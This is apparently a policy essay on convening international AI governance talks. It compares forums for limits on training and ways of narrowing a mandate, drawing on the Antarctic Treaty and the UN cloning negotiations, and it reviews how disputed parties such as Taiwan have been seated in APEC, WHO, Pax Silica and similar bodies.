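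| September call | Testing, incidents, a possible institution | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | None | Nothing | No, but proposes meetings at capability thresholds |
| Paris call | Evaluation, early warning, responsibilities | Six states, ten companies, civil society groups | Evaluation work through existing institutes | Nothing | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | European and other states that join | Conference of the parties | Legal duties, without penalties | Excludes most research and development |

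A bilateral forum is the natural place to agree on a limit on training, because neither the United States nor China will hold back unless the other does. The two governments can also speak more frankly without others present, and they can discuss military uses, which the UN Dialogue has to avoid. But no third party would be there to confirm what they agreed if they later disagreed about it, and their accounts of Shenzhen already differ. A bilateral deal would also depend on the two presidents and a trade truce.

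Small groups work faster and can include the companies, whose staff know what happens in a training run. The Paris call obtained promises of access that no UN text contains. Yet the governments that signed it have jurisdiction over only a few of the leading developers. They can write good tests and keep a record of incidents that the two big powers might later use, but they can't settle how fast those powers train models. A convener who invites only willing parties should not expect the others to follow just because the text is sound.

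A universal forum gives a voice to countries that would suffer from an accident without taking part in the race. Any limit would also need their support, because otherwise developers could move their data centres to a country outside the deal. The UN's size is a smaller problem than the American refusal to accept global regulation and a mandate that excludes military AI.

At the end of 2026 no existing mandate expressly covers limits on training. The US–China dialogue comes nearest in practice, because its mandate to discuss "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include them and the governments that matter most already take part. A convener would only need to persuade Bessent and He to put the subject on the agenda, without amending the mandate. The September call mentions verification and thresholds, so its wording is closer to the subject, but it has no meetings where anyone could negotiate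 them.

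## Setting a narrow scope

A broad mandate, such as the US–China dialogue's "risks and benefits", lets one government raise almost any subject and the other fill the meetings with easier ones. Conveners who want a definite result usually write a narrower mandate. They can list the permitted subjects, exclude named ones, add a without-prejudice clause, or limit the talks to a technical question.

### Four ways to narrow a mandate

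A list of permitted subjects suits governments that already know what they want to produce. Members must agree to extend the list before anyone can raise another subject, so cautious governments can see in advance everything they might have to discuss. In a consensus forum, a list also favours members content with the status quo, because any one of them can block an addition. The weakness of a list is that it omits problems nobody had noticed when it was drafted.

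An exclusion leaves the whole field open to discussion except for the subject it names, as in the Arctic Council's footnote on military security or the non-military limit on the UN's AI Dialogue. An exclusion is useful when one subject would keep an indispensable government away from talks that could otherwise cover a lot. That government gains most, because it can take part in everything else without being pressed on the matter it guards most closely. Disputes then tend to be about what the exclusion covers, and they are hardest to settle when the same activity involves both excluded and permitted subjects.

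Some disputes can't be avoided because they bear on nearly everything the parties do. These need a without-prejudice clause, which lets the parties work together without weakening their legal positions. Both sides gain some security, especially the side whose case would otherwise weaken with time. The clause disadvantages a government that had hoped to win slowly by building and occupying until the others gave up.

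Governments can postpone a political argument by asking experts only what is technically possible, as the nuclear powers did in 1958 with a test ban. This works best when governments really do disagree about facts. It benefits countries with strong laboratories, whose experts have the most to contribute, and governments that want a delay. The choice of experts can itself cause a dispute. UN talks on human cloning opened in February 2002 with a day of briefings by five experts, from the United States, the Philippines, Spain, Israel and Chile. Syria and Iraq objected that the panel did not fairly represent the Arab countries or Islam (Isasi and Annas, 2003, *Arbitrage, Bioethics, and Cloning*).

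### Negotiation arithmetic

Leaving out an issue can change which deals are possible. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) pointed out that people who study negotiation often take the issues and parties as given, although the negotiators can change both. He wrote that adding or subtracting an issue can give one side a gain through the use of power, create or enlarge a *zone of possible agreement* (the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal), or shrink or eliminate that zone.

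This table shows what two neighbouring governments, A and B, each gain or lose compared with no deal. The numbers are illustrative. Each government signs only if its total is above zero.

| Issues in the deal | Worth to A | Worth to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood warnings | +3 | +2 | Both sign |
| A disputed island | −6 | +5 | A refuses |
| Flood warnings and the island | −3 | +7 | A refuses |
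| Fishing rights | +4 | −1 | B refuses |
| A railway | −1 | +4 | A refuses |
| Fishing rights and the railway | +3 | +3 | Both sign |

If B insists on settling the island question together with the flood warnings, A refuses and nobody gets any warnings. If B drops the island, the deal on warnings goes through. B wouldn't gain by compensating A for the island, because it is worth only 5 to B and A would want at least 6 for it.

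Fishing rights and the railway, by contrast, need to be negotiated together. Each fails alone because one side loses by it, but together they leave each side 3 better off. A convener who separated them to keep the talks simple would prevent this deal.

Bargaining power matters if A would lose less by giving up the island, say only 2. The package with flood warnings is then worth +1 to A and +7 to B. A would much rather have the flood warnings alone, at +3, but if B can convincingly refuse to sign anything smaller, A does better to accept the package than to get nothing. By widening the agenda, B gains 5 and A loses 2 compared with a deal on flood warnings alone.

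Real negotiators have no such table. Governments exaggerate the cost of their concessions, and Sebenius warned that complexity, transaction costs and unforeseen relationships between issues can upset the analysis. The sums above hold only if flood warnings are worth the same whatever happens to the island. If B's voters would treat a flood agreement that omits the island as surrendering it, flood warnings alone might be worth −2 to B instead of +2, in which case the narrow deal would fail too.

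Packages that link several issues have had mixed results in large UN negotiations, and seem to have helped least with the part that would cost governments most. In 1982 Ronald Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because he objected to its rules for mining the deep seabed. Informal consultations appeared to have removed the obstacles to general membership only twelve years later, according to *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*. The negotiators did this by changing how the mining rules would work rather than dropping that costly issue. In climate talks, Jepsen (2011) found in *Fra konflikt til kompromis* that linking issues had contributed to agreements on technology, deforestation, adaptation and finance, but less to one on cutting emissions.

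### Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. According to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*, other countries recognise none of these claims, while the United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim", meaning they claim nothing now but say they would have grounds to. A conference on who owned the continent would probably have made no progress, because any claim it confirmed would have been a loss for another country present.

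But the governments with scientists in Antarctica did want the research to continue, and none of them wanted to pay for an arms race on the ice. Twelve of them, including all seven claimants, the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. Article IV made this possible. Its first paragraph protects three groups of states separately:

- A state with a claim does not renounce it by joining.
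- A state with only a basis of claim does not give up or weaken that basis.
- A state that rejects other countries' claims, or accepts them, does not prejudice its position on recognition.

The second paragraph stops these positions from changing. In the text published by the United Nations (1961), no activity while the treaty is in force can be "a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim", and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Without this paragraph, any British hut or Soviet airstrip could have become evidence in a later ownership dispute, and governments would have had to protest against each other's research to protect their legal positions. The United States runs a station at the South Pole, where most of the claimed sectors meet. Under Article IV, the station gives the United States no title and does not weaken the existing claims.

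Having set sovereignty aside, the parties agreed to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes, to share scientific results, and not to explode nuclear devices or dump radioactive waste there. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) also highlights the right of inspection, under which all areas, stations and equipment "shall be open at all times". A country that let foreign inspectors into territory it claims would ordinarily appear to doubt its title, but Article IV removes that worry. The treaty also leaves inspectors and exchange scientists under the jurisdiction of their own countries, to avoid disputes over whose law applies.

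The arrangement has lasted for more than sixty years, through the Cold War and the 1982 war between Argentina and the United Kingdom, both claimants. Mining put it under the most strain. Scientists can share a glacier without knowing who owns it, but a mining company needs someone to grant it title, which also raises the question of who receives the royalties. The parties finished a convention to regulate mining in 1988, but Australia and France refused to sign it, largely on environmental grounds, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. Article IV survived partly because the ban prevented the activity that would have tested it most.

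### The UN negotiation on human cloning

In 2001 France and Germany took much the same approach to human cloning, trying to separate a point of agreement from a dispute. To clone an organism, scientists usually replace the nucleus of an egg cell with the nucleus of a cell from an adult's body. If the egg then divides, it may grow into a very early embryo. Two kinds of cloning share these steps and differ in what happens to the embryo. In *reproductive cloning*, a doctor would implant it in a uterus so that it could develop into a baby. In *research cloning*, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists use it to grow stem cells for study or treatment.

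Almost every government wanted to ban reproductive cloning, and fertility doctors such as the Italian Severino Antinori were announcing plans to try it. Governments were deeply divided over research cloning, which some saw as the deliberate destruction of human life and others as a source of cures. France and Germany therefore proposed a binding ban on reproductive cloning alone. Once it was in place, negotiators could deal with other techniques in a protocol or a separate convention. A French diplomat speaking for both countries said that the ban could be "worded in a single sentence". Both countries had already banned all human cloning at home, so they were not protecting research of their own.

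They took the proposal to the General Assembly rather than to UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, partly because the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. Isasi and Annas report that the Germans thought it wrong to leave out such a powerful country. The United States later led the opposition to them.

The work started easily on 12 December 2001, when the Assembly set up a committee, open to all member states, on a convention "against the reproductive cloning of human beings". The committee first had to draft a negotiating mandate, including a list of the legal issues to cover, and it never got past that step. In late February 2002 the United States told the committee that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be a false ban, because people would take research cloning to be permissible. Italy argued that "human cloning is really a single process". Supporters of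 a total ban also said that nothing in the committee's own mandate confined them to reproductive cloning.

*Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2006) records that ten sponsors of the original resolution, including Italy, Spain, Portugal, Nigeria and Uganda, later opposed the narrow approach. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, reports in *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* that by the autumn of 2002 about 40 countries wanted the treaty to cover research cloning, enough to prevent a consensus.

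Several governments looked for a compromise. Mexico suggested a moratorium on all human cloning while the talks continued. The Netherlands wanted a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a ban of at most five years on research cloning. South Korea proposed provisions on research cloning that each state could accept or reject, and Malaysia proposed a fast track for one subject and a slow track for the other. None of these proposals won enough support, and the delegates postponed the matter for a year.

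Germany's position then shifted after its parliament, the Bundestag, told the government early in 2003 to change course, because many members disliked a treaty that seemed to approve of research cloning indirectly. That autumn the committee had two rival drafts. Costa Rica, with the United States and 43 other countries, asked for a mandate to ban all human cloning. Belgium and 13 co-sponsors, including the United Kingdom and China, wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each state ban, suspend or regulate other human cloning. These drafts were only meant to frame instructions to the negotiators (UN News, 2003).

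On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years, "without prejudice to national positions". Belgium supported the motion because a vote on either draft would be divisive. Spain objected that Iran was presenting a substantive decision as a procedural one. The vote was 80 in favour and 79 against, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations press report.

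The majority consisted of governments with different aims. Some, like the United Kingdom, wanted to protect research cloning. France and Germany opposed it at home but expected nothing good from a negotiation dominated by a fight over its purpose. Others were undecided. The Center for Genetics and Society believes that Costa Rica's side would have had the votes for its mandate without the postponement. But that side's majority can't have been very secure. In December, Costa Rica tried to overturn the delay and to retitle the agenda item "human cloning" instead of "reproductive cloning", but diplomats told CBS News that it then settled for a one-year delay because it lacked the votes.

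The talks resumed in 2004 with the same two proposals. This time the committee avoided a vote on a treaty by agreeing to work on a non-binding declaration. Italy supplied the text, which the committee approved in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The full Assembly approved it on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members supported it. Germany voted in favour and France against.

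The declaration asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. One government can read this as a total ban and another as permission to continue, and South Africa said the ambiguity was deliberate. In the United Nations account of the debate, the British delegate said the Assembly had missed an opportunity to ban reproductive cloning. Singapore complained that others had "hijacked" the initiative. Nearly everyone had accepted a ban on reproductive cloning at the start, but after more than three years there was no treaty even on that.

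### Why one scope held and the other did not

The most important difference is what the parties wanted from the dispute they set aside. Argentina and the United Kingdom each wanted to keep a claim, and Article IV let both keep theirs. Supporters of a total cloning ban considered cloning gravely wrong and wanted to stop scientists in other countries from doing it. A without-prejudice clause can protect a government's position, but it gives nothing to a government that wants to change what others do.

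Some UN delegates in New York proposed something close to such a clause. Their wording was similar to that of a protocol against reproductive cloning that the Council of Europe had adopted in 1998, which left the meaning of "human being" to each country's own law. Arsanjani notes that supporters of a total ban found the proposal unacceptable. This made sense from their point of view, since the wording would have let the United Kingdom decide that an embryo in a British laboratory was not a human being.

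The two treaties also differed in what leaving out the dispute would signal. Article IV states outright that joining the Antarctic Treaty changes nobody's position on sovereignty. The Franco-German plan just left research cloning out, and the Americans believed that this would imply approval. This belief had a weak legal basis, because the treaty would not have stopped any country from banning research cloning. But enough governments and parliamentarians shared the worry to matter politically, and they considered the narrow treaty worse than no treaty.

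The parties also had less to lose from failure in the cloning talks. In the Antarctic talks, they faced expensive rivalry over a whole continent if they didn't reach an agreement. Little would happen without a cloning treaty, because no country had offered to host reproductive cloning and few people wanted it. Isasi and Annas suggested that the world might have a ban in practice even without a convention. A government could therefore block the treaty on principle without expecting cloned babies to result.

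The decision rules probably mattered too. In Washington, twelve governments had to accept the same treaty, so nobody could hope to outvote a claimant. The General Assembly's legal committee traditionally works by consensus, but the Assembly can also vote. Once Costa Rica's side believed it might win a vote, it had less reason to accept only part of what it wanted. Two cases can't show how much each cause mattered, but a convener can check for all of them before the talks begin.

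### Who controls the agenda

Critics of narrow mandates object that an exclusion often removes the most dangerous part of a subject and leaves delegates to negotiate the rest. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave the theory behind this objection in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), arguing that a group has power when it wins open decisions, but also when it can keep threatening questions from being decided. On this view, a scope exclusion may mean that the strongest participant got its way before the first meeting.

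Article IV gives the critics some support. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their basis for claiming territory and gained access to the whole continent. The seven claimants kept claims that most of the world had never accepted. Countries that were poor or still colonies in 1959 had no claims to preserve, and the treaty bars its parties from making new ones. From 1983 Malaysia and other developing countries complained in the General Assembly that a small club was running Antarctica without them.

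Weaker states often prefer a wide agenda for the same reason. If they have little to trade on one subject, they can link it to others and withhold agreement on all of them. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes Ernst Haas, who in 1980 called the broad package in the law of the sea talks a "strategy adopted by the weak", but it rejects his view that the package was artificial. This disagreement matters to a convener because one government may see a package as a tactic while another sees it as a fair description of the problem.

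The cloning talks fit the theory less well, because the most powerful state in the world demanded the wider agenda and two middle powers defended the narrow one. Strong governments want whichever scope suits them, so a convener should ask who proposed an exclusion and what that government would otherwise have to discuss.

Supporters of narrow mandates reply that a wider agenda may yield nothing. The cloning talks are their best example, since the demand for a complete ban helped prevent a partial one. I would not rely on this example too heavily, because the narrow side also refused to compromise, and nobody knows what a longer negotiation would have produced.

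A narrow agreement is easiest to defend if it is worth having on its own and doesn't make the excluded problem harder to solve. The Antarctic Treaty meets both conditions because it kept soldiers and nuclear explosions away from disputed land without deciding who owned it. An agreement would not meet them if it mainly helped governments claim they had dealt with a danger while the worst of it continued.

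### Choosing a scope and watching it

A convener can take the decisions in this order:

1. Estimate what each party would gain or lose on each issue compared with no deal. Delegations will say more in private, though they will still overstate the cost of concessions.
2. Drop an issue if it costs a necessary party more than the rest of the package gives it and nobody can make up the difference. Keep an awkward issue if it is some party's main reason to sign.
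3. Ask how each party would interpret an agreement that left the dropped issue out. Offer a without-prejudice clause to those who fear for their own position. Those who want to change other countries' behaviour will need a concession elsewhere, or the talks will have to go ahead without them.
4. Choose the form. A list suits a product that the parties can already describe, an exclusion suits a wide field with one forbidden subject, and a technical question suits a disagreement about facts.
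5. Write down who decides doubtful cases and how the parties may change the scope. If a simple majority can widen it, somebody will start counting votes.
6. Say when, and in what forum, the parties may return to the issue they have dropped.

There were early signs in the cloning talks that their scope would not hold. The clearest came within eleven weeks of the founding resolution, when a major participant declared the narrow agreement worse than none. Delegates then began to argue about what their mandate meant, and some of the original sponsors changed sides. Another sign was that the compromise proposals dealt almost entirely with which kinds of cloning to cover. The resolution had also listed penalties, jurisdiction and monitoring, but delegates had little reason to discuss enforcement while they disagreed about what the treaty should cover.

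Opposition within an initiator's own country is an equally serious warning sign. After the Bundestag objected, Germany could no longer defend its original plan with much conviction. The last sign was the fight over postponements and the title of the agenda item, and by then it was probably too late for a treaty. A convener who notices the earlier signs still has time to take the narrow text to a smaller group that wants it. The Council of Europe had shown with its 1998 protocol that a smaller group could agree on such a text.

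## Seating disputed parties

Talks with a well-chosen scope can still fail because of disputes over who may take part. Taiwan is the hardest case for AI. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, so governments that wanted to track them would need its help. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, and most other governments do not recognise it as a state. Taipei lost its place in nearly all UN bodies after the General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971. Diplomats have since tried every common way of seating Taiwan.

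| Seat | Rights | Who must consent | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member under an agreed name | Attends, speaks and shares in decisions | All existing members, and any rival joining at the same time | Very hard to end formally, but a host can obstruct single meetings |
| Observer | Attends and sometimes speaks, without a vote | The members, or the head of the secretariat where the rules allow | The members end it, or nobody renews the invitation |
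| Guest of the chair | Whatever the chair offers for one meeting | The chair, provided no powerful member objects | When the meeting closes |
| Expert in a personal capacity | Speaks as an individual and cannot commit a government | The organiser and the expert, and often the expert's government in practice | With the expert's term or the project |
| No seat, but a separate way to sign | Takes on duties, usually without a say in the text | One partner or treaty-keeper willing to accept the signature | Under the exit clause, or when the partner withdraws |

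### Full membership under another name

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), which began in 1989 as an informal forum on trade, was the first intergovernmental body Taiwan joined after 1971. APEC calls its members "economies", so it could admit Taiwan without describing it as a state.

A British diplomatic file, FCO's *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) 1991* (1991), records that Beijing proposed observer status rather than membership for Taiwan and Hong Kong, and that the existing members did not favour the idea. South Korea, which was to chair the next ministerial meeting, negotiated with China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. By late August it had a consensus to admit all three together, so neither Beijing nor Taipei would be a member while the other was still applying.

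APEC ministers met in Seoul in November 1991. Their joint statement (APEC, 1991) lists "Chinese Taipei" in alphabetical order between Singapore and Thailand. The only observers it names are three regional bodies, including the secretariat of the South-East Asian group ASEAN.

To join APEC, Taiwan accepted a different name and limits on whom it could send. It sends ministers with economic portfolios rather than its foreign minister. When APEC's leaders began holding summits in 1993, Taiwan's president stayed away because of China's opposition, and Taipei has since sent retired officials or business executives instead.

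APEC set out the terms of membership in separate memoranda of understanding with Beijing and Taipei. Taiwan's foreign ministry, as reported by Taiwan News, says Taipei's memorandum provides for participation on an equal basis and does not mention "one China", the principle that Taiwan and the mainland belong to a single country. The ministry says that in Beijing's memorandum APEC was only "taking note of" that principle. Both governments could join because neither had to sign the other's position. Each also had its own document to cite in any later disagreement about what Taiwan's membership meant.

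### Equal treatment at Shenzhen

That disagreement became acute when China hosted APEC in 2026. Members choose a host by consensus, so Taiwan could have objected in November 2024. Its officials brought up new Chinese legal guidelines that threatened "die-hard" supporters of Taiwanese independence with the death penalty, but then let the decision through. According to Taipei Times (2024), they maintained that Beijing now had to keep its promises to the other members, including equal treatment.

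China gave written assurances about the safety of participants, but a year later its foreign ministry said that the key to Taiwan's participation was compliance with the one-China principle and the memorandum, "rather than any safety issues" (Taipei Times, 2025). The United States answered that it insisted on full and equal participation for every member. By then Taiwan had consented to the host, giving up its best means of pressure.

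The meetings of 2026 mostly went better than this exchange suggested. Taiwan's chief trade negotiator led a delegation to the trade ministers' meeting in Suzhou in May, and analysts told the South China Morning Post that both sides seemed to want to preserve a workable status quo. In September the labour minister, Hung Sun-han, said after returning from another ministerial meeting that he had enjoyed the same rights as other members, according to Focus Taiwan's *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting* (2026). But in the same month China stopped the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, from attending a small-business meeting in Guangzhou.

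Taipei appointed Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, as its envoy to the APEC leaders' summit in Shenzhen and asked for a written guarantee of equality, dignity and security. The Straits Times' *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy, calls for written guarantees* (2026) reports that China had sent its invitation by email. Taipei had wanted a Chinese official to deliver it in person, as one did when China last hosted in 2014.

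Shih said on his return from the APEC summit that Taiwan's delegation had taken part on an equal footing. He had talked to Donald Trump, shaken hands with Xi Jinping and urged the other economies to share responsibility for steering AI, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán asegura que participó "en pie de igualdad" en la cumbre APEC* (2026). An official was more critical the next day. He described 17 rounds of talks with Beijing about Taiwan's participation, and said that China had not met expectations over the invitation and that its conduct would not set a precedent, according to Fakti.bg's *Taiwan reports cases of improper treatment by China during APEC meetings*.

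Both accounts come from the Taiwanese side, which had reasons to show that its envoy succeeded and to record its complaints, but the accounts are compatible. More than 400 Taiwanese officials and representatives attended APEC meetings in China during the year, while one minister could not. Full membership protected the delegation as a whole, but the host still had some control over individual meetings. China's control ends after this year because Vietnam hosts in 2027.

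The United States, China and Taiwan are all full members of APEC, so a convener who needed all three for talks on AI could use their existing seats. Beijing would probably resist if the subject moved from economics towards security, because the 1991 agreement that admitted both China and Taiwan was about an economic forum.

### An invitation that nobody renewed

Taiwan held a weaker seat at the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's members. From 2009 to 2016 its health minister attended as an observer under the name Chinese Taipei. Observers can attend open meetings and see non-confidential documents. They can also make statements if the chair invites them and the meeting agrees, but they cannot vote.

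Each spring the organisation's director-general, Margaret Chan, invited Taiwan to that year's meeting, though the members never adopted a decision giving it this status. She could do so because Beijing had stopped objecting. Taiwan's president from 2008, Ma Ying-jeou, accepted a formula under which both sides said there was one China but differed over what that meant, and relations improved quickly.

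Observer status gave Taiwan less practical access than it appeared to offer. The health organisation also holds hundreds of technical meetings, and by Taipei's count it rejected most Taiwanese requests to attend them between 2009 and 2019. Taiwan's minister sat in Geneva as Chinese Taipei, but a 2010 secretariat memorandum, made public the following year, told staff to refer to the island in the organisation's documents as a province of China, a name Taipei had never accepted.

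In January 2016, Taiwan's voters elected Tsai Ing-wen, who did not accept Ma's formula. That year's invitation came late and for the first time cited the General Assembly's 1971 resolution and the one-China principle. The new government sent its minister anyway. In 2017 Taiwan received no invitation, and its allies tried but failed to put the matter on the Assembly's agenda. Because Taiwan's seat depended on an invitation, nobody had to expel it or defend its removal in a vote.

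The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, offered Taiwan even less. Taiwan manages a busy block of airspace, and its controllers need to know the agency's safety rules. In 2013 the president of ICAO's council invited the head of Taiwan's aviation authority, as his guest, to the agency's assembly, which meets every three years. The Taiwanese delegation could follow the meetings, but the invitation covered only that assembly. In 2016, after the change of government in Taipei, ICAO sent no invitation to the next assembly and said it followed the UN's one-China policy.

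A guest invitation is useful for a first contact because the chair can make it without asking members to settle the guest's status, and can drop it without giving a reason. Taiwan's experience in both agencies suggests that a chair's or director's authority to invite has little practical effect if a powerful member objects, whatever the rules are.

### Experts who speak for themselves

A convener can avoid the question of representation by inviting people as *experts in a personal capacity*, who speak only for themselves, as members of the UN's scientific panel on AI do. The convener needs only each expert's agreement, although a government may be able to refuse the expert a travel permit or put pressure on their employer.

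Even the participation of scientists can cause an argument. In February 2020, Taiwanese scientists joined an online World Health Organization meeting on research into the new coronavirus. China's government said it had approved their participation, while Taiwan's said it had arranged this directly with the WHO and needed nobody's approval. The scientists took part anyway, since the dispute over permission did not affect what they could say about the virus.

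Contacts between scholars may last longer than those between officials. Feng (2024), in *Political scientists' Track II diplomacy*, studies how Chinese and Taiwanese political scientists dealt with each other over the International Political Science Association in the 1980s. ("Track II" means talks by people outside government.) He presents the association as an exception to the usual view that Beijing wins contests over membership. Because the association was non-governmental, the case is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a body where states make the decisions.

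Experts can explain how to monitor a data centre but cannot promise that anyone will be allowed in to do it. They suit the early stage of talks, when governments want to know what is possible.

### Three places to sign the test ban

The last option involves no seat. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They wanted as many signatures as possible, but the United States did not recognise East Germany and the Soviet Union did not recognise the government in Taipei.

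A treaty normally has one *depositary*, a government or official that keeps the original, receives signatures and ratifications, and tells the other parties about them. A depositary in Washington would have had to deal with East Germany as a state, and one in Moscow would have had to do the same for Taiwan. The negotiators therefore appointed all three of their governments:

1. Each depositary opened a copy of the treaty for signature in its own capital.
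2. A government could sign in any of the three capitals and deposit its ratification in any of them.
3. Each depositary told the other two about the signatures it received. It could refuse to accept such a notice from another depositary without undoing the signature.

East Germany signed only in Moscow and Taiwan only in Washington. West Germany had feared that the treaty would strengthen East Germany's claim to be a state, but signed in all three capitals after American assurances that the treaty implied no recognition.

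This worked partly because the treaty required so little contact between its members. Each party had to refrain from certain explosions, which other countries could often detect from a distance. The treaty created no organisation, so East German and American diplomats did not have to sit on the same committee. Talks on training would probably need regular meetings and some access to data centres. Having three places to sign would help only once the text was final.

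However, inspectors can check a party that has no seat and that most governments do not recognise, provided another government is willing to support the arrangement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 used the same three depositaries, and Taiwan ratified it in Washington. The International Atomic Energy Agency ended Taiwan's membership after 1971 but has continued to inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

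A disputed party that signs separately can even gain a share in decisions. Taiwan has one of the largest tuna fleets in the Pacific, and limits on catches would mean little if its boats ignored them. A 2000 convention on Pacific fish stocks therefore created a category called a "fishing entity". Such an entity agrees in a separate document to be bound by the rules, and may then take part in the fisheries commission's work, including its decisions. China belongs to the same commission. Because the founders defined the seat by fishing activity, they did not have to address Taiwan's sovereignty.

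### Taiwan's place in Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. The State Department left Taiwan, seemingly an obvious founding member, off its advance list of participants for the group's first meeting, held in Washington in December 2025. An official fact sheet later credited Taiwan with "guest contributions". Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs the initiative, insisted that Taiwan was "at the table". He said Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic talks with Taipei (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit*, 2025).

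In January 2026, American and Taiwanese representatives signed a separate statement endorsing the principles of Pax Silica's founding declaration (Taipei Times, 2026). Taiwan's Office of the President said the two sides would also prepare joint working groups. Nine more participants, including Germany and the European Union, signed the declaration at the second Pax Silica summit in June. Taiwan sent its deputy minister for digital affairs and remained what OCAC News, a Taiwanese government outlet, calls a "non-signatory participant".

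Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August (Kertai, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). On 15 November ten governments, including those of India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Taiwan was not among them (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). So Taiwan has attended and contributed to Pax Silica, and has accepted its principles through a bilateral text, but has signed neither of the group's declarations.

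Helberg's explanation may be true, but it is probably incomplete. Japan and India also have economic talks with Washington, and they signed. Some signatories may not want their names beside Taiwan's on a document about national security, and Washington may have wanted to avoid another quarrel with Beijing just before the Shenzhen summit. American officials have hinted that Taiwan could sign later, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

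The arrangement gives Washington what it needs most, a commitment from Taipei, without asking any other government to take a position, but it puts Taiwan at a disadvantage. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) sets out the signatories' shared view of which technologies are sensitive and proposes five working groups to act on it. Much of that technology comes from Taiwanese factories, but Taiwan has no guaranteed say in what the groups decide and would have to rely on Washington to speak for it.

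### The empty places at Stockholm

In June 1972 the UN held its first large conference on the environment, in Stockholm. The General Assembly had invited all members of the UN, its specialised agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Diplomats often used this formula because it meant nobody had to judge which applicants were states. West Germany was not yet in the UN but qualified because it belonged to several of the agencies. East Germany belonged to none, so the formula excluded it.

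The Soviet Union demanded equal treatment for East Germany. Attempts to compromise by letting East Germans take part without a vote failed, and the Soviet Union and most of its allies boycotted the conference, though Romania attended. Representatives of 113 states adopted a declaration and an action plan without the Soviet Union, one of the world's largest industrial polluters.

The dispute ended within months. The two German governments signed a treaty on their relations in December 1972, and both entered the UN in September 1973. The Soviet Union took a seat on the governing council of the UN's new environment programme. Its absence from Stockholm did less lasting damage than it might have, because the conference produced recommendations that a latecomer could accept. A superpower could not easily join a year late if the negotiation had already fixed each country's limits on AI training.

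Everyone in 1971 knew which German state the seating formula would admit, so it was neutral only in appearance. A convener who borrows a standard list, such as the members of an existing organisation, should check which disputes the list would settle before calling the choice technical.

### One objection against a company

Seating companies and civil groups raises the same problems, although they don't claim to be states. Between 2021 and 2025, all UN members could take part in a working group on the security of information technology, which discussed attacks on computer networks and states' duties to each other in preventing them. Private companies own many of those networks and are often the first to notice an intrusion.

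The states spent months arguing over how to admit outsiders and settled on a rule in April 2022. Non-governmental organisations with consultative status at the UN could register. Everyone else, including companies, had to apply, and the chair circulated the names to all member states. An applicant got in only if no state objected. An objecting state had to inform the chair but did not have to give its reasons.

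In July 2022 such objections kept out about thirty applicants. Russia made most of the objections, and it blocked organisations including Microsoft and the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva group that helps victims of cyberattacks. Ukraine objected to several Russian organisations. Accredited organisations could only attend formal meetings, speak in a session set aside for them and send in papers, so the rejected applicants could not have blocked anything themselves.

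The chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, held informal meetings that rejected organisations could join. Delegates who wanted the organisations' advice could still hear it, but the governments that had objected to them did not have to attend.

A group of states led by Canada and Chile wanted a more open accreditation rule for the Global Mechanism, the permanent forum that would follow. But under the final report of July 2025, which states adopted by consensus, accreditation still depends on the absence of objections. This is unsurprising, because governments that had used the veto also had to consent to any rule that removed it. A better rule should be adopted before a forum decides to work by consensus. The founding text could say, for example, that an applicant is admitted unless a majority objects, or that a state must publish its reasons for objecting.

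### Tiers for the AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the AI summits began with nine countries and the European Union as members, but not China.

 Shortly before the network first met, in November 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested three tiers:

- *Core members* are countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent. They vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares.
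- *Associate members* are countries whose public work on AI safety is at an early stage, or which the core members hesitate to work with closely. They join working groups, see some of the shared material and follow decisions without a vote.
- *Observer members* can be other governments, international organisations, universities, companies or even individuals. They give expert advice in particular working groups and have no formal part in decisions.

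The researchers offer two ways to include China. The network could admit the Chinese government as an associate, much as the British hosts at Bletchley Park invited Chinese officials to only some meetings. Or it could admit particular Chinese bodies or people as observers instead of the government. Their candidates include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a policy institute at Tsinghua University, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and a research academy inside China's industry ministry, which runs its own tests of AI models.

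One proposal is to start disputed parties as observers in a working group with one project and a fixed end date. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project. This is a sensible precaution because it lets either side stop without an expulsion.

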